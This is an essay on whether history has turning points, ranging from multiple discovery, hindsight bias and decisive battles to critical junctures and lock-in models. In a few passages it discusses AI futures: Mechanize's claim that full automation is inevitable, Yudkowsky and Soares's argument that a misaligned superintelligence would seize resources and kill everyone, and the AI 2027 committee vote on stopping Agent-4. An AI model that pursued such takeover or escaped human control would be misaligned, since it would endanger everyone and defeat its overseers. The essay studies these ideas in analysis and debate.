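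In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton noted that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many people tried and failed. Nobody therefore knows how many capable researchers a problem needs before a solution becomes likely. He warned that if funders supported only one group to avoid duplication, the discovery might be "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He also thought that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them to do so.

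The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance alone could produce a similar pattern. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, about 368 apples will have nobody reaching for them, 368 will have one person, 184 two and 61 three. The proportions of twos and threes roughly matched the multiple discoveries Merton had counted. If science works like this, many discoveries have several discoverers even though more than a third of those available go unmade in any one round. Later researchers can still make the remaining discoveries, so Price's model is consistent with eventual discovery, but not with prompt discovery once conditions are ripe.

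The list also counts quite different achievements as the same one. It pairs Kant's account of the origin of the solar system (1755) with Laplace's far more detailed one (1796). It pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin for the principle of hydrostatics, although they lived some eighteen centuries apart and Stevin had read Archimedes. For the flying machine, it names the Wright brothers alongside Samuel Langley, whose unmanned models flew but whose full-sized aeroplane crashed into the Potomac. Ogburn and Thomas marked many of their entries as doubtful. In general, the more loosely someone describes an invention, the easier it is to find a second inventor. It is much safer to say that somebody would have built a flying machine by 1910 than that somebody would have built the Wrights' machine by 1903.

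### Mechanize and the fixed future of AI

*The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, applies the structural argument to AI. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that physical limits and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to a captain steering a ship. Barriers can slow the water but will not stop it reaching the bottom. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. In particular, they argue that companies will build AI agents that replace human workers completely, because such agents will be far more useful than tools that need a person to operate them. They conclude that the only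 real choice is whether to speed this up or leave it to others.

The founders have a commercial interest in this conclusion. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, and those with doubts about the work may find it easier to accept if they think someone else would do it anyway. Their evidence still has to be judged on its merits.

Aluminium is the best case for the view that structures set the outcome. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to extract the metal by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Better generators had recently made large electric currents affordable. If either man had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at almost the same time.

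The jet engine and the telephone are less clear examples of independent invention. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937, but Whittle's patent had been public for several years, so von Ohain's work may not have been fully independent. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress. Historians have long disputed whether Bell improperly learned what Gray had filed. Both inventors had a close rival, as substitution requires, but in each case one may have borrowed from the other.

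Barnett and colleagues also consider technologies that people have tried to stop. They accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but note that other sources of energy could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. They also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded, and American controls on encryption software, which collapsed in the 1990s.

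The history of nuclear weapons supports only part of this case. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States, with the help of spies, and Britain, France and China followed by 1964. Once the bomb was known to be possible, no single country could have prevented it for long by refusing to build it. But alliances, treaties and political choices did much to limit how far the weapons spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them. No country has used one in war since 1945.

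Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample. They answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country a real advantage, so one generation of restraint is little evidence against their thesis. This is reasonable, but it narrows the thesis to the claim that people cannot forgo technologies that bring a quick, overwhelming advantage and have no good substitute. Advanced AI may well be such a technology, but the aluminium and telephone cases do not show that it is, because nobody was trying to prevent either one.

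Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies to the essay point by point. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI meant to serve individual people instead of replacing them, so he too has a commercial interest. He begins with the essay's claim that isolated civilisations converge on the same technologies, such as the wheel. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys and built long, straight roads, but they had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed barrows, and that the Incas loaded llamas but never harnessed them to anything. Knowing how to make something is evidently not always enough for a society to use it.

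Drago's main argument is that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, even if they cannot prevent any of them. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for decades while they were too expensive to compete, which helped make them cheap. The United States put people on the moon long before any market would have paid for it. Drago says the AI boom also began with choices that ordinary incentives did not require. For example, Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit.

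These examples show that deliberate effort can make a technology arrive sooner, but not that a society can give up something that offers a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues already allow for hastening and delay. Substitution also applies to Drago's AI examples. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google and Anthropic already had unreleased chatbots, so if OpenAI had waited, the boom might have come only a year or so later.

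Even so, the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. If a reliable way to control advanced AI will take five years to develop and advanced AI will arrive in four, delaying advanced AI by two years changes the outcome, even though both technologies were coming anyway. The essay treats delay as unimportant because it predicts that full automation will turn out well. Someone who expects full automation to bring serious danger has good reason to want more time.

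Drago also objects that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable, since its defenders can say that any technology people did not develop must not have offered a decisive advantage. Their answer to the example of cloning comes close to this. The thesis would be easier to test if they named the decisive technologies in advance, as they have for AI. Drago is less persuasive when he says that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to work for it, because a person can be sure that something will happen and still want it sooner.

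### A structural forecast of catastrophe

Structural arguments can be pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Developers train a very large network until it behaves well rather than writing its goals directly, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting AI to be misaligned in ways nobody can predict or correct in time. A system much more capable than humanity would then use the world's resources for its own ends. In their view, a company's good intentions would make no difference, whether it was American or Chinese, because it would not know how to build them into the AI.

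Yudkowsky and Soares think the end result is much easier to predict than the events leading to it, just as anyone can foresee that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking its molecules. If they are right, the committee vote in *AI 2027* matters much less than the scenario's two endings suggest. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain still builds a superintelligence about six months after the vote, and by their argument that system should be as deadly as Agent-5's successor.

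Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still choose not to build superintelligence, and they call for an international treaty to stop the work everywhere. Mechanize's founders, by contrast, think advanced AI will inevitably be built and expect the result to be good. Anyone who accepted both that someone will certainly build superintelligence and that it will kill everyone would have no hope left. But the two claims rest on separate evidence, because the Mechanize essay relies on the history of inventions, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an account of how training works.

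The weakest point in their structural claim is the fourth condition for substitution, that a substitute's action has much the same effect. That condition holds if aligning a superintelligence is far beyond every developer. Many AI researchers think the difficulty is uncertain and that careful testing, better methods or a few extra months might be enough to succeed. If so, two companies could build equally powerful systems with very different results, and it would matter greatly which company built one first.

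## The case that turning points are constructed afterwards

Those who credit individuals and those who credit structures disagree about what changes the course of events, but both usually assume that historians find turning points in the record. Some philosophers and theorists of historical writing think historians put them there. The claim that no turning point exists until somebody arranges events into a story is easy to confuse with a much weaker one, that nobody can recognise a turning point until some time has passed. The weaker claim has good support, and it is already a problem for anyone who wants to name a decisive month in advance.

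### Danto's perfect witness

On 23 May 1618, Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors and their secretary out of a castle window. All three survived, but the revolt grew into a war that lasted until 1648. The American philosopher Arthur Danto used this war as an example in a 1962 article, and developed the article's argument in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). *Narrativity and Historical Writing*, by Lorenz, Berger and Brauch, describes Danto's book as the first to make narrative an explicit philosophical issue about history.

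Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything the moment it happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it down immediately. The Chronicler could describe the Defenestration of Prague in 1618 in full, but could not write "The Thirty Years War begins", because nobody could yet know how long the war would last. Danto called this a narrative sentence, one that describes an event by referring to a later one. Similarly, the Chronicler could record the birth of a boy named Isaac Newton, but not the birth of a famous scientist. Calling an event a turning point also describes it by what came later, so the Chronicler could not identify any turning points.

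Danto thought this set history apart from science. *What did Danto show?*, a recent reply, accepts the argument about the chronicler but finds the same difficulty in science. When a population of animals splits in two, for example, no biologist can tell whether a new species is forming, because that depends on what happens over many later generations.

The reply also distinguishes this problem from a lack of concepts. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and missed the scratched rocks and stranded boulders a glacier had left around them. Darwin later wrote that a burnt-down house could not have told its story more plainly than the valley did. The two men had the evidence in front of them and lacked only the concept they needed to recognize it. In Prague in 1618, what would make the day important had not happened yet, so no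 further investigation at the time could have revealed it.

Even so, the importance of the event is not a matter of opinion. *What did Danto show?* points to the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first would have changed the second. If stopping the nobles in Prague would have prevented the war, their act caused it, no matter who tells the story or how late we find out. Danto's argument also allows for forecasts. A truce between Spain and the Dutch Republic was due to expire in 1621, so a well-informed observer in 1618 could have judged a large war likely, though not one lasting thirty years. Researchers have since tested Danto's thesis statistically on diplomatic records.

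### White on plots, and the replies

The American historian Hayden White defended the stronger claim in *Metahistory* (1973). He argued that historians make sense of events by emplotment, which means arranging them into a recognisable kind of story. *Stories About History* (2002), an essay on history teaching, lists White's four kinds as romance, comedy, tragedy and satire. In a romance the hero triumphs over the world, and in a comedy people in conflict are reconciled. A tragedy ends in a fall that teaches the survivors something about their limits, while a satire shows people who never had much control over events. Among White's examples, the French historians Jules Michelet and Alexis de Tocqueville agreed on most of the basic facts of the Revolution of 1789, but Michelet wrote it as a romance and Tocqueville as a tragedy.

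Hayden White held that when historians tell the same events as different kinds of story, the facts cannot settle which version is right, because no series of events is tragic or comic in itself. On this view, an event becomes a turning point through the plot a historian gives it. The same vote could be the hero's victory in one history and the fatal mistake in another, and a historian who started the story ten years later might leave it out.

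*Stories About History* accepts that White showed how much interpretation goes into history, but rejects the more relativistic conclusions. White himself conceded in a 1992 essay on Nazi Germany that the facts would justify dismissing a comic or pastoral history of the Third Reich presented as literally true. If facts can rule out a plot in that case, they can count against plots in other cases too, so the disagreement is about how often they do.

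The philosopher David Carr went further in *Time, Narrative, and History* (1986), arguing that people already have a beginning, a middle and an end in mind when they act, so historians are not adding stories to a shapeless past. Someone baking bread measures, kneads and waits in order to get a loaf, and changes the plan if the dough fails to rise. Groups do the same when they pursue a shared goal. The philosopher Noël Carroll argued in 1990 that White had confused selecting events with inventing them. A historian of a political campaign leaves out nearly everything its members did, but each of the remaining steps may really have led to the next. *Knowledge and Narrative* (van den Akker, 2025) also defends narrative as a way of knowing about the past.

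Carr and Carroll's replies are convincing about plans but less so about turning points, because the ending that makes an event important is often unintended. The nobles in Prague had a story in mind when they walked into the castle, but it did not include three decades of war.

### Abbott on the later course

In *On the Concept of Turning Point* (1997), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott explained why turning points take time to recognize. He argued that the concept always refers to two moments, one when something changes and a later one when enough time has passed on the new course to show that the direction really is different. Until the second moment, an observer cannot tell a lasting change from a temporary one.

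*Turning points* (2008), an essay written during that year's financial crisis, is about how anyone living through such a crisis could tell whether it was a turning point. One of its examples of a false turning point is Nguyen Van Thieu, who took office as president of South Vietnam in 1967 amid announcements of a new era. The old policies continued, and the country kept sliding towards defeat. The committee of economists that dates American recessions avoids such premature announcements by waiting, and it announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier.

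A small calculation shows how long it can take to tell whether a break with the past will last. Suppose only one in twenty apparent breaks lasts. Each year after a lasting break has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the new course, while each year after a false one has a 50 per cent chance of fitting it by luck. Every year that fits multiplies the odds of a lasting break by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The odds start at 1 to 19, reach about even after five such years, and are about 19 to 1 after ten.

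With these numbers, an observer who has seen four years on the new course can already put the chance of a lasting turn at better than one in three. Under Abbott's rule, people can therefore still say something about a turning point before the outcome is known, but confident early claims are usually overconfident. The delay is also a practical problem when there is little time to act. The committee in *AI 2027* would have to act long before anyone could confirm that its window had existed.

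### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Knowing how events ended lets historians say true things that no witness could have said, but it can also mislead them about what witnesses could have known. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, now called hindsight bias, in three experiments with students in Israel.

In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chance of each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff gave some students only the passage. For the others, he added a sentence reporting one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. Each outcome went to a different group, so most of these students received a false report.

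| Outcome of the war | Average estimate with no outcome reported | Average estimate by students told of this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability after reading that it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points.

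The reports also changed which facts the students thought important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a scale from one to seven, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Fischhoff quoted the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Fischhoff also suggested that people may reason backwards from the outcome and so miss the other ways things could have gone, just as someone who solves a maze from the exit misses the wrong turnings.

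The first experiment does not prove that the students made a mistake, because learning that the Gurkhas won tells a person something about the Gurkhas and might reasonably raise the estimate. Fischhoff's other two experiments address this objection. In the second, he asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still higher than those of students who had not known it, in 13 of 16 comparisons and by 9.2 points on average. In the third, students who had read the report guessed how students without it had answered, and the average error was 8.7 points. The students in these two experiments overestimated what they and other people could have foreseen.

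Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 people and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, also lists a failed attempt from 2024, but its wording is so close to the Brazilian study's that both may describe the same project.

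The wider evidence for hindsight bias is stronger than the evidence from this one design. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reviews studies that found the bias in many experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis and the courts. Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might reduce it. The bias is probably real, but its size when people read short passages about unfamiliar wars is uncertain.

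Hindsight bias can hide a real turning point by making the outcome look likely all along. But it also leads people to give extra importance to earlier facts that fit the outcome, and some of those facts then look like turning points.

### Foreshadowing after the fact

In 1994 two American literary critics, Gary Saul Morson and Michael André Bernstein, published books that criticised this habit on moral grounds. Novelists and playwrights can foreshadow because they have already chosen the ending. Gibson (2021), in an essay on Morson's idea, gives the example of Shakespeare's Juliet, whose early words hint at her fate. In real life, nobody plants such hints. Morson uses the word backshadowing for the foreshadowing people read into events after learning the outcome. He thinks it leads them to treat chance and other possible futures as illusions.

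In *Foregone Conclusions*, Bernstein applied the idea to writing about the murder of Europe's Jews. He objected to books that judge the Jews of Austria and Germany as if they should have seen what was coming. One was Aharon Appelfeld's novel *Badenheim 1939*, in which Jewish holidaymakers at an Austrian resort fuss over concerts and pastries while officials prepare to deport them. Readers know about the death camps but the characters don't, so ordinary behaviour looks like wilful blindness. Bernstein and Morson both recommended "sideshadowing", which means showing the other futures that were possible at the time and that people had reason to expect.

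Roy Arthur Swanson, who reviewed Bernstein's book, noticed that Bernstein came close to laying down a rule for writers, though he wanted theory only to illuminate how they work. Such a rule would sometimes mislead. Some people in the 1930s, including the Centre Party's chairman, did warn of great danger, and about half of Germany's Jews had left the country by the time the war began. An account that left out such warnings would also be false. A warning differs from a backshadow in that someone drew the conclusion at the time, and dated documents can often show whether anyone did.

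### Decisive battles

Military historians have argued about turning points for longer than scholars in most fields. In *The Fifteen Decisive Battles of the World* (1851), the English historian Edward Creasy listed battles from Marathon in 490 BC to Waterloo in 1815. He counted a battle as decisive if the opposite result "would have essentially varied the drama of the world" ever afterwards, a test he took from another historian, Henry Hallam.

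Creasy's theatrical language suits his list, in which the battles lead up to the world his readers lived in. European armies fought in all fifteen. Saratoga, an American victory over the British in 1777, made the list partly because the United States had since become important. The historian Mads Mordhorst suggests that besides asking what would have happened if events had gone differently, we should ask, "What if other stories had been told?" A Chinese or Ottoman historian writing in 1851 would have chosen other battles, and might have described them just as accurately.

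Valmy, where a French army stopped a Prussian invasion in September 1792, shows how a battle can come to be seen as a turning point. The two sides mostly exchanged cannon fire, and only a few hundred men were killed or wounded. Goethe, who was with the Prussians, described telling the soldiers that evening that a new era in world history had begun and that they could say they had been there. Creasy repeated the remark, but Goethe had published it thirty years after the battle, when he and his readers knew what the French Republic and Napoleon had done since.

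Other battles on the list do badly by Creasy's own test. If Napoleon had won at Waterloo, he would still have faced several hundred thousand Austrian and Russian troops already on their way to France.

Cathal Nolan extended this criticism to warfare in general in *The Allure of Battle* (2017). He argued that attrition, the slow exhaustion of men, money and supplies, has settled most major wars between great powers. At Cannae in 216 BC, Hannibal destroyed one of the largest armies Rome had ever assembled, but the Romans raised new legions, avoided another such battle for years, and won the war in 201 BC. Nolan also thought that stories about decisive battles have encouraged leaders to start wars in the hope of winning quickly.

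Phillips O'Brien, in *How the War Was Won* (2015), denied that the Second World War had any decisive battles. He argued that the Allies won mainly by using air and sea power to destroy German and Japanese equipment before it reached the front, or to stop factories from making it. By most estimates, the Germans permanently lost about 300 tanks and assault guns in their attack at Kursk in July 1943, one of the most famous tank battles in history. Their factories were making close to a thousand a month at the time.

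Attrition takes time, though, and a country can lose before its factories matter. In May 1940 France and Britain had at least as many tanks as Germany, yet France was out of the war within six weeks. Nolan and O'Brien can reply that Germany still lost in 1945, which is a good answer to the question of who would win the war. But the fighting in those six weeks decided who would govern France for the next four years.

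Creasy's choice of battles depended on when and where he was writing, as White would expect. But historians have used troop numbers and production figures to show that some of these battles were not decisive, which would make no sense if decisiveness existed only in the story a historian tells.

### How the deputies reinterpreted the Bastille

William Sewell, an American historian and sociologist, showed in *Historical events as transformations of structures* (1996) that people can also make a turning point while living through it. He defined a historical event as a chain of occurrences that contemporaries notice and that lastingly changes structures. Most breaks with routine do not become events in this sense because the authorities suppress them, ignore them or explain them away. His example of one that did was the fall of the Bastille, which he also discussed in *Logics of History*.

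On 11 July 1789, Louis XVI dismissed his popular minister Jacques Necker and began to surround Paris and Versailles with troops. Parisians armed themselves. On the morning of 14 July a crowd took at least thirty thousand muskets from the Invalides, a military building, and then crossed the city to the Bastille, an old fortress and prison, to get gunpowder. Nearly a hundred attackers died. The crowd found seven prisoners inside, four of them forgers and three insane.

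The National Assembly's minutes record the fall of the Bastille as "disastrous news" that stopped all discussion. The next day, deputies worried that the violence would strengthen the king. By 16 July, however, he had ordered the troops away, and a delegation had returned from Paris describing joyful crowds. When the comte de Lally-Tollendal proposed a motion against political violence on 20 July, other deputies attacked it as an insult to the Parisians, and Robespierre asked what could be more legitimate than rising against a plot to destroy the nation. On 23 July, after a crowd had murdered two more officials, even the conservative deputy Malouet contrasted the new killings with 14 July, which he called "a national insurrection against despotism".

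Until that month, the French had used the word "revolution" for any great change in the affairs of a state. By 23 July it could also mean a people rising up and rightfully imposing a new political order. In Sewell's view, this interpretation was part of the event. The Assembly based its authority on the new account of 14 July, and from then on any crowd could claim to be the people in arms.

The Bastille came to be seen as the turning point in large part because of its story. The historian Jacques Godechot judged the bloodless capture of the Invalides more important militarily, because it showed that the king could not count on his soldiers to resist the Parisians. But writers had been describing the Bastille as a dungeon of tyranny for decades, and the fighting there produced martyrs.

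Sewell's case is strong evidence that people can recognize a turning point without waiting for historians, but it gives less reason to trust their foresight. The crowd had gone to the Bastille for gunpowder, and the deputies changed their view only after seeing the king give way, so they recognized the turning point only after some of its consequences had appeared. They were also wrong about where events were heading. Jean-Joseph Mounier told the Assembly on 16 July that a statue of a good king would soon stand on the ruins of the fortress, but the Republic guillotined that king in January 1793. Sewell accepts that historians have to set the limits of an event "post hoc". He dates this one from 12 to 23 July because he is tracing the idea of revolution, and a historian of the Paris militia might choose other dates.

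### Stories that stipulate their ending

*AI 2027* states that December 2027 was probably humanity's last chance to keep control, which is a narrative sentence about something that has not happened. A historian can write "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" because the next thirty years left records, but Kokotajlo and colleagues had to invent the later years. The committee's vote passes Abbott's test within their story, because the story follows the new course for almost three years after the vote. But the same writers invented both the vote and those years, so the years cannot be evidence that a real vote would have such an effect.

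A vivid ending may also seem more likely than it should. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that Chen and colleagues, in a study of 608 people, found hindsight bias in judgements about the future as well, though the study concerned results that people believed had already occurred. Reading a scenario is closer to an experiment that the psychologist John S. Carroll published in 1978, in which people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning.

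Scenario writers have one advantage over historians because they set out their chain of causes before anyone knows the outcome. Critics can therefore challenge each link without being influenced by what happened. The theorist of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon doubts that some technological futures can be told as a story at all, but a story at least gives critics something definite to examine.

Two endings are better than one, but in both, everything depends on the committee's vote. A writer using sideshadowing would add others. In one, the committee votes to continue, and the researchers still find proof against Agent-4 a month later. In another, it votes to slow down, and a rival company makes the same mistake the following spring.

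## The case that choices count in short windows and then lock in

Many political scientists and economic historians take a position between those who credit single choices and those who credit structures. They think institutions usually limit what people can change, but that a war, a depression or a collapsing government sometimes loosens those limits for a while and creates a critical juncture. What people choose then can last for generations, because others plan around it. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on this research, trace the concept to the German sociologist Max Weber, who compared certain ideas to switchmen, the railway workers who set a train's track.

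This view of history is closer than the others in this debate to the plot of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, an alarming discovery opens a window for a decision, a committee decides, and powerful AI systems make the decision permanent.

### Measuring how critical a juncture was

Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period has to be short compared with the process it starts, so ten years can be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year. Choices also have to be more likely to affect the outcome during the period than before or after it.

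A juncture is critical only for particular outcomes. A crisis that remakes a country's political parties may leave its courts and army much as they were. Capoccia and Kelemen also count a period as critical if people seriously considered a new course but narrowly rejected it. They warn that scholars who study only the crises that ended in change cannot tell why those crises led to change and others did not.

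They compare junctures on two measures. One is the probability jump, which they define as the rise in the outcome's probability from its lowest point just before or during the juncture to its level afterwards. The other is temporal leverage, the length of the legacy relative to the length of the juncture. They suggest one way to combine the two:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

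Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterward. T₀ is how long the juncture lasted, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The score is higher when the jump from P₀ to P₁ is large and leaves the outcome close to certain. The logarithm of T₁/T₀ stops ancient events from scoring highly just because they are ancient.

Capoccia and Kelemen's formula gives a score of about 1.6 to decisions taken over one month that raise the chance of some outcome ten years later from 10 to 60 per cent. It gives about 0.1 to a decision that takes an hour and raises the chance of an outcome ten hours later from 90 to 95 per cent. They offer the formula as a way to see what rival accounts disagree about, and do not expect historians to calculate the scores.

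The formula has two weaknesses that matter for a story about a vote. First, the score depends on how narrowly a historian dates the decision. Narrowing the month of decisions to a single day raises the score from 1.6 to 2.7, although the events are the same. Second, the formula compares the probabilities before and after a choice, rather than the probabilities under each option. If everybody expects a committee to vote yes, a yes vote barely changes the probabilities, even if a no would have led to a very different outcome. Comparing the chances after each possible vote avoids this problem.

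One of Capoccia and Kelemen's cases is Germany in January 1933, as the historian Henry Turner described it in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996). Turner argued that Germany could no longer return to full democracy by then, but could still have had a military government. The choice lay with about a dozen men, and Turner concluded from their papers that they were free to decide either way. The temporal leverage was high, since one month of intrigue led to twelve years of Nazi rule. If Turner was right, the most critical choices came seven weeks before the deputies whom Ermakoff studied voted on the Enabling Act. A military government was a realistic alternative, because many officers disliked Hitler and the Nazis had just lost votes in an election. It is less clear how long generals could have governed a country with six million unemployed and several hundred thousand Nazi stormtroopers.

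Capoccia and Kelemen also compare two moments in the growth of European law. The Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, included an article that let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. National judges found the Court a useful ally, litigants used it to fight domestic battles, and the flow of cases let it build a body of law that now works much like a constitution.

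In 1963 and 1964, the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and that it overrides national law. Capoccia and Kelemen consider these rulings much less of a turning point than the treaty article. The Court wanted more power and had a steady supply of cases, so it could have established these principles a few years later if it had not done so then. A choice matters less when the same body will get the same chance again, much as Plekhanov argued that Napoleon mattered less because others could have taken his place.

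### What opens a window and what comes through it

Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints, from productive conditions, which produce the result while those constraints are loose. In France in 1940, the German victory was a permissive condition because it discredited the Third Republic without determining what would replace it. Pétain's prestige and Laval's campaign among members of parliament were productive conditions that would have achieved little in an ordinary year. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo is a permissive condition because it makes stopping Agent-4 possible without making it likely.

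The American political scientists Dan Slater and Erica Simmons pointed out in 2010 that the result can also depend on causes from before the window opened. *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia's later review of the field, describes their idea of critical antecedents, which are earlier differences between countries that combine with what people do during a shared crisis to send the countries in different directions. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the Black Death to show how a shock can magnify such differences. The plague made labour scarce all over Europe. In England, peasants gradually won their freedom, while in much of eastern Europe, lords imposed a harsher serfdom, though no single decision caused this divergence. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it to modest differences that already existed, such as weaker towns and better-organised landlords in the east.

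Capoccia answers that earlier conditions often leave the result open. Demand for a fairer British parliament, for example, had risen and fallen since the mid-eighteenth century without producing reform. The sociologist Thomas Ertman argues that the Reform Act of 1832 depended on personal choices by a few politicians, including the Duke of Wellington. In November 1830, as prime minister, Wellington told the House of Lords that the existing system needed no improvement, and his government fell within about two weeks.

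The result may also be something nobody wanted. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas found that Catholic parties formed in several European countries in the late nineteenth century even though both the Church and conservative politicians had opposed forming them. The parties grew out of the moves each side made in response to liberal attacks on the Church, and they played a leading part in European politics for most of the next century. No such party formed in France, where conditions seemed just as favourable. Knowing what every member of a committee wants may therefore not be enough to predict what their decision will lead to.

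### Labour and politics in Latin America

*Shaping the Political Arena* (1991), by Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier, is the best-known study of critical junctures. It compares how eight Latin American countries first gave trade unions a legal place in politics during the first half of the twentieth century. In Brazil and Chile, the state took the lead, legalising unions but controlling them closely in the hope of keeping workers out of party politics. In the other six countries, a party or political movement took the lead and sought workers' support. In Mexico, for example, President Lázaro Cárdenas brought the main unions and peasant organisations into the ruling party in the 1930s.

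Collier and Collier argued that these differences shaped politics for decades. The Mexican party could count on organised workers and kept the presidency until 2000 without a successful coup. In Brazil and Chile, no broad centrist party had a comparable hold on the unions. Politics there became increasingly polarised, and the armed forces seized power in Brazil in 1964 and in Chile in 1973.

Party leadership did not reliably prevent coups. Argentina and Peru also brought labour in through political movements, and their armies repeatedly banned those movements and overthrew governments. Collier and Collier accounted for this by subdividing the six countries into three types, with only two countries in each. The Cold War is a rival explanation for the coups in Brazil and Chile, since the United States encouraged the opponents of both governments.

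The junctures were also long, lasting between nine and 23 years, and Collier and Collier accepted that earlier conditions strongly shaped the apparent choice in some of them. Their work is good evidence that a formative period can have a long legacy, but much weaker evidence that one decision can, because each country's period included hundreds of decisions by presidents, employers, generals and union leaders.

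### Path dependence and Pólya's urn

Scholars explain these legacies by path dependence, a process in which earlier events change the chances of later ones, so the order of events matters. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), an essay on the sociologist James Mahoney's work, quotes a stricter definition, in which earlier conditions cannot explain the events that start the process. Collier and Munck note that other scholars prefer to research how contingent each juncture was.

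Mahoney distinguished two kinds of path-dependent sequence. In a reactive sequence, each event provokes the next, as when the killing of Franz Ferdinand led to an Austrian ultimatum to Serbia, then to Russian mobilisation, and then to a German declaration of war. In a self-reinforcing sequence, each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. This second kind can end in lock-in, a state that has become very hard or impossible to leave.

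The mathematician George Pólya devised a model of self-reinforcement. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The proportion of red balls swings widely at first and then settles near a fixed value. Before the first draw, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so red's expected final share is 1/2.

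If the first ball is red, the urn then contains two red balls and one black. Red's expected final share rises to 2/3, because the expected final share in this process always equals the current share. Red's chance of ending with a majority rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The first draw therefore matters a great deal, but black still has one chance in four of ending with the majority.

Now suppose that the first hundred draws split evenly, leaving 51 balls of each colour. One more red ball makes 52 out of 103. This raises red's expected final share by only about 0.005, and its chance of a final majority from 50 to about 54 per cent. The final share now has roughly a 95 per cent chance of falling between 0.4 and 0.6, a much narrower range than at the start.

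No single draw from the urn settled the final share. Uncertainty about that share, measured by its variance, falls on average by a third after the first draw, and in total by half after two draws, five sixths after ten, and about 98 per cent after a hundred. A historian could truthfully say that the early draws fixed the result, but would be mistaken to search the record for one decisive draw.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

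In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model in which one technology ends up with the whole market. People choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order, and half naturally prefer A while half prefer B. Each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, because it gets cheaper, better or easier to find help with.

Suppose that people choosing between technologies A and B value their favourite at ten points more than the other, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value. While the two have similar numbers of adopters, everyone picks their favourite, and the lead moves back and forth at random, as if decided by coin tosses. Once A is eleven adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. Arthur proved that one technology or the other eventually locks in. With these numbers,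 lock-in takes 121 adopters on average.

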